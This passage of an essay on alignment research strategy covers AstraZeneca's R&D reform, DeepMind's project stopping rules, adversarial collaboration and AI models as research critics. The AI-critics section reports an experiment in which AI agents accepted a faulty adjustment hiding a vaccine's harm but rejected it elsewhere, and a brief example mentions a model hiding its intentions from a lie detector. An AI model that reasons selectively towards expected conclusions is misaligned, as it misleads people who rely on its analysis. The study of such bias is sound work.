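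AstraZeneca's own review blamed the incentives. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that managers judged teams by how many compounds they had in active testing, so teams promoted anything that met a minimal standard. Many also added back-up molecules that were slight variations on the main drug. One project had seven back-ups, and all failed because of the same toxic effect. In 40% of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team said it had lacked either clear data linking the drug's target to the disease or a good animal model of the disease. These teams may have believed in their drugs, but the company gave them little reason to find out whether they were right.

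From 2011, AstraZeneca asked teams to explain why their drug should affect the disease and to justify each project under five headings: the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. In pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*, Mene Pangalos describes this as a change from "milestone seeking behaviour" to "truth seeking behaviour". In 2018 the company reported that the share of candidate drugs that got through phase III trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

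This is the most impressive result for any remedy in the field, but AstraZeneca's employees wrote the analysis and had no comparison group. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail in trials, lists other things that changed at the same time, including the methods for checking targets, choosing patients and assessing safety. A new chief executive also arrived in 2012, cut back research and concentrated it on fewer areas. The company started from a low point, so some improvement was likely anyway. But a return to normal would not have taken it to 19%, since BioPharma Dive puts the industry's overall success rate at 6%, although the two figures probably count from different stages. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the results cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and that novel biology would be a harder test.

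A company can also easily raise its success rate by trying fewer things. A company that starts 100 drugs with a 4% success rate finishes about four, and so does one that starts 21 with a 19% success rate. The second company saves a lot of money but doesn't produce more medicines. AstraZeneca's early portfolio did shrink after the reform. If a funder rewarded alignment groups for the share of their projects that succeed, the groups could likewise improve their record by dropping the risky ones.

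AstraZeneca also nearly lost a good drug when it wrote off olaparib, a cancer treatment. Its scientists insisted that the drug could help patients with a particular genetic mutation. The company revived it, and regulators in Europe and the United States approved it in December 2014. The scientists' attachment to the drug may have helped, but they had a specific reason to think that the earlier trials had included the wrong patients.

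Funders and conferences also reward alignment researchers for things they can count, such as papers and new features. A manager at Marta's laboratory could copy the most transferable part of AstraZeneca's reform by praising a well-run test that ends a project as much as one that extends it. But the manager could never check the policy against a regulator's decision, as AstraZeneca could.

### Time limits and proxy tasks

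Google DeepMind's interpretability team published detailed rules for when to stop its own projects, after concluding that it had spent too long on measures that taught it little. Researchers set a time limit before starting an exploratory project, and the team aims to drop a direction within two weeks if there is no sign that it is working. Every few days, the researchers ask themselves what the main idea is and whether they have found anything interesting. When the time is up, they review the project, ideally with someone who isn't working on it, and may extend it once with a new limit. The team accepts that some research, such as designing new kinds of model, needs longer.

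By the end of the time limit, the researchers should be able to show that their insight helps with a proxy task. The team chooses the task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such sentences but miss a model that hides its intentions. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy might differ from what they care about.

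The rules leave a gap because the team lets researchers pick the proxy task after they have seen their results. Suppose a researcher tries ten tasks, and a worthless method has a 10% chance of looking good on each. The chance that it looks good on at least one is about 65%. Someone who wants the method to work will remember the task it passed. The researcher can fix this by predicting the result on one further task and running that task once.

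A two-week limit also applies only to individual projects, not to the agenda. Marta could start and drop 26 projects a year and keep working on sparse autoencoders for the rest of her career. She would need a second rule that tracks results across projects. If each project has a 40% chance of success in a promising agenda and a 15% chance in an unpromising one, six failures in a row are about eight times more likely if the agenda is unpromising. Someone who began 60% confident that the agenda was promising should drop to 16%. No single failure would have looked decisive, so she would have to keep a list of them.

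The Google DeepMind team supports its rules with examples from its own work but doesn't compare projects with and without limits. It also describes a successful group that works differently. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. The DeepMind team thinks that Lindsey's group has unusual advantages and that most researchers need stricter limits. That may be right, but researchers who dislike limits will also tend to think they are unusual.

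### Getting opponents to work together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why, or design a test that could show which of them is right. The best-known recent example compared two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex is central to this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system form a unified whole, and it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Leading proponents of both theories agreed on conflicting predictions in advance, and a neutral group tested those predictions by recording the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

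The results, published in Nature in 2025, went partly against both theories. The researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and they generally did not find the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Some of each theory's other predictions succeeded. The proponents kept their theories, stressing the successful predictions and arguing that the failures could reflect the limits of the measurements or the design.

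They may have been right, and no one should expect a single experiment to overturn an entire theory. The method still helped everyone else, because the predictions were on record and readers could see which ones had failed before hearing the explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar for AI risk in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Half were concerned, all of them experts in relevant fields, and half were sceptical, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. The institute reported that the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and that neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected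 even one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the gap. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal article on the study.

As Little's result implies, the lack of movement fits unbiased people with very different starting beliefs as well as it fits biased ones. The odds implied by 20% are about 200 times those implied by 0.12%. For a sceptic to reach the concerned group's view, the discussions would have had to provide evidence about 200 times likelier if that group was right than if the sceptics were. Two months of exchanging arguments that most participants had probably met before could hardly do that.

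An alignment group would get more from the method by using it on questions that can be answered quickly. Marta and her visiting colleague could agree on the software version, the tasks and the winning margin, then rerun the comparison together. Marta could no longer object to the old software, and they would stop arguing about whether the comparison was fair. They still wouldn't learn much about whether interpretability will reduce risk.

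### AI models as critics

An AI model has no students or grant to protect, and it can read a theory of change in seconds. Barrett and colleagues propose using several models as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. They adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see the others' estimates and then revise their own. Other people could repeat the procedure exactly, which they can't do with a human panel, but the models can give the same wrong answer every time.

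Yang's experiment, which put different labels on identical numbers, is the best evidence so far of how such critics might go wrong. He first asked four AI agents which of several claims was more likely. All four, for example, rated alcohol a likelier cause of throat cancer than a COVID-19 vaccine. He then ran the agents 1,800 times on invented data about medicine, elections and war.

The main medical task used data on 20,000 imaginary patients in which the exposure caused harm. An agent could hide much of the harm by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which is a mistake because both came after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 based its final answer on this adjustment in 66% of runs when the exposure was a vaccine and in 6% when it was alcohol. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 72% and 40%.

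Yang used a second dataset to test whether the agents believed that the adjustment was right for vaccines. In this dataset, the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. Neither agent based its answer on the adjustment in any vaccine run. They seem to have accepted it when it led to the conclusion they expected and rejected it when it didn't. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, by which he means reasoning that protects a prior belief. "Confirmation bias" would be the better term here, since nothing in the study shows that the agents wanted anything.

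Clearer instructions helped. GLM-5.2 found the harm in only 12% of the original vaccine runs. This rose to 28% when Yang specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when he also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure. With the alcohol label, it found the harm every time. The fourth agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much more consistent and never based its answer on the faulty adjustment. Yang's reading of its records suggests it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the results.

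If Marta asked an AI agent to assess her comparison, its answer might therefore depend on what it already believed about sparse autoencoders. It would have learned much of that from text by people who work on them, or by their critics. Asking several models would help less than she might expect, because they could agree just from having learned from similar text. Yang's four agents held nearly the same beliefs before they saw any data.

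Marta can test an AI critic by giving it the same results twice, in separate sessions, with the names of the two methods swapped. If it favours the same name both times, she should ignore its verdict. She can't test a human reviewer this way, because the reviewer would remember the first reading. She could also call the methods "method A" and "method B" from the start, although the AI critic might recognise them from the details. Nobody has yet tested whether AI critics make researchers' impact claims more accurate.

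### Whether theories of change prevent breakthroughs

Critics can only attack a theory of change that somebody has written down. Richard Ngo thinks that choosing research by its theory of change steers people away from important discoveries. In a comment on the Google DeepMind team's post, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their work would change the world before they had developed their theories, and considering only plans likely to bring benefits within ten years. He thinks the most important breakthroughs usually come from curiosity and a wish to find deep truths. He also worries that much of the field now looks only for modest improvements, and that new researchers may never learn that they could aim for a real understanding of intelligence. He considered the Google DeepMind team's approach more principled than much of the work he had in mind.

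The team had answered a version of this objection in the post. It conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights, but thought that researchers already do too much of it. In its view, the hard part is knowing which ideas are great, not persevering with them. It described the two-week limit as a point at which researchers consciously decide whether to continue. They can work on the same hard problem for years while trying one approach after another. In the comments, Rohin Shah, the team's senior colleague, objected that many people sincerely believe modest improvements can greatly reduce the risk.

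Neither side has much evidence. We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the curious people who worked just as hard and found nothing. The team gave no figures for its side either.

Ngo's argument could also protect a failing agenda. After the critic cuts her estimate to 13%, Marta might say that understanding neural networks will matter in ways no one can foresee. This may be true, but it applies equally to many other curiosity-driven projects, so it gives her no reason to prefer sparse autoencoders. And if nobody can trace how the research will reduce risk, Marta has no basis for saying 20%, and she should ask for money to do basic science without making an impact claim.

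A funder could reserve part of its budget for such requests and judge them by a different standard. The Google DeepMind team suggests that a proxy task can be a surprising prediction that follows from a researcher's explanation. An experiment must be able to refute the prediction. Curious researchers can pass that test without a theory of change, and colleagues can check the result within months.

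Undirected research can also do harm. Another commenter replied to Ngo that curiosity had driven most AI progress until recently, and so had helped create the danger that alignment researchers are trying to reduce. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the AI field put this aside when it began to chase measurable results. Either way, a funder who accepts that nobody can predict the benefits of curiosity-driven research still has to ask who else could use the findings.
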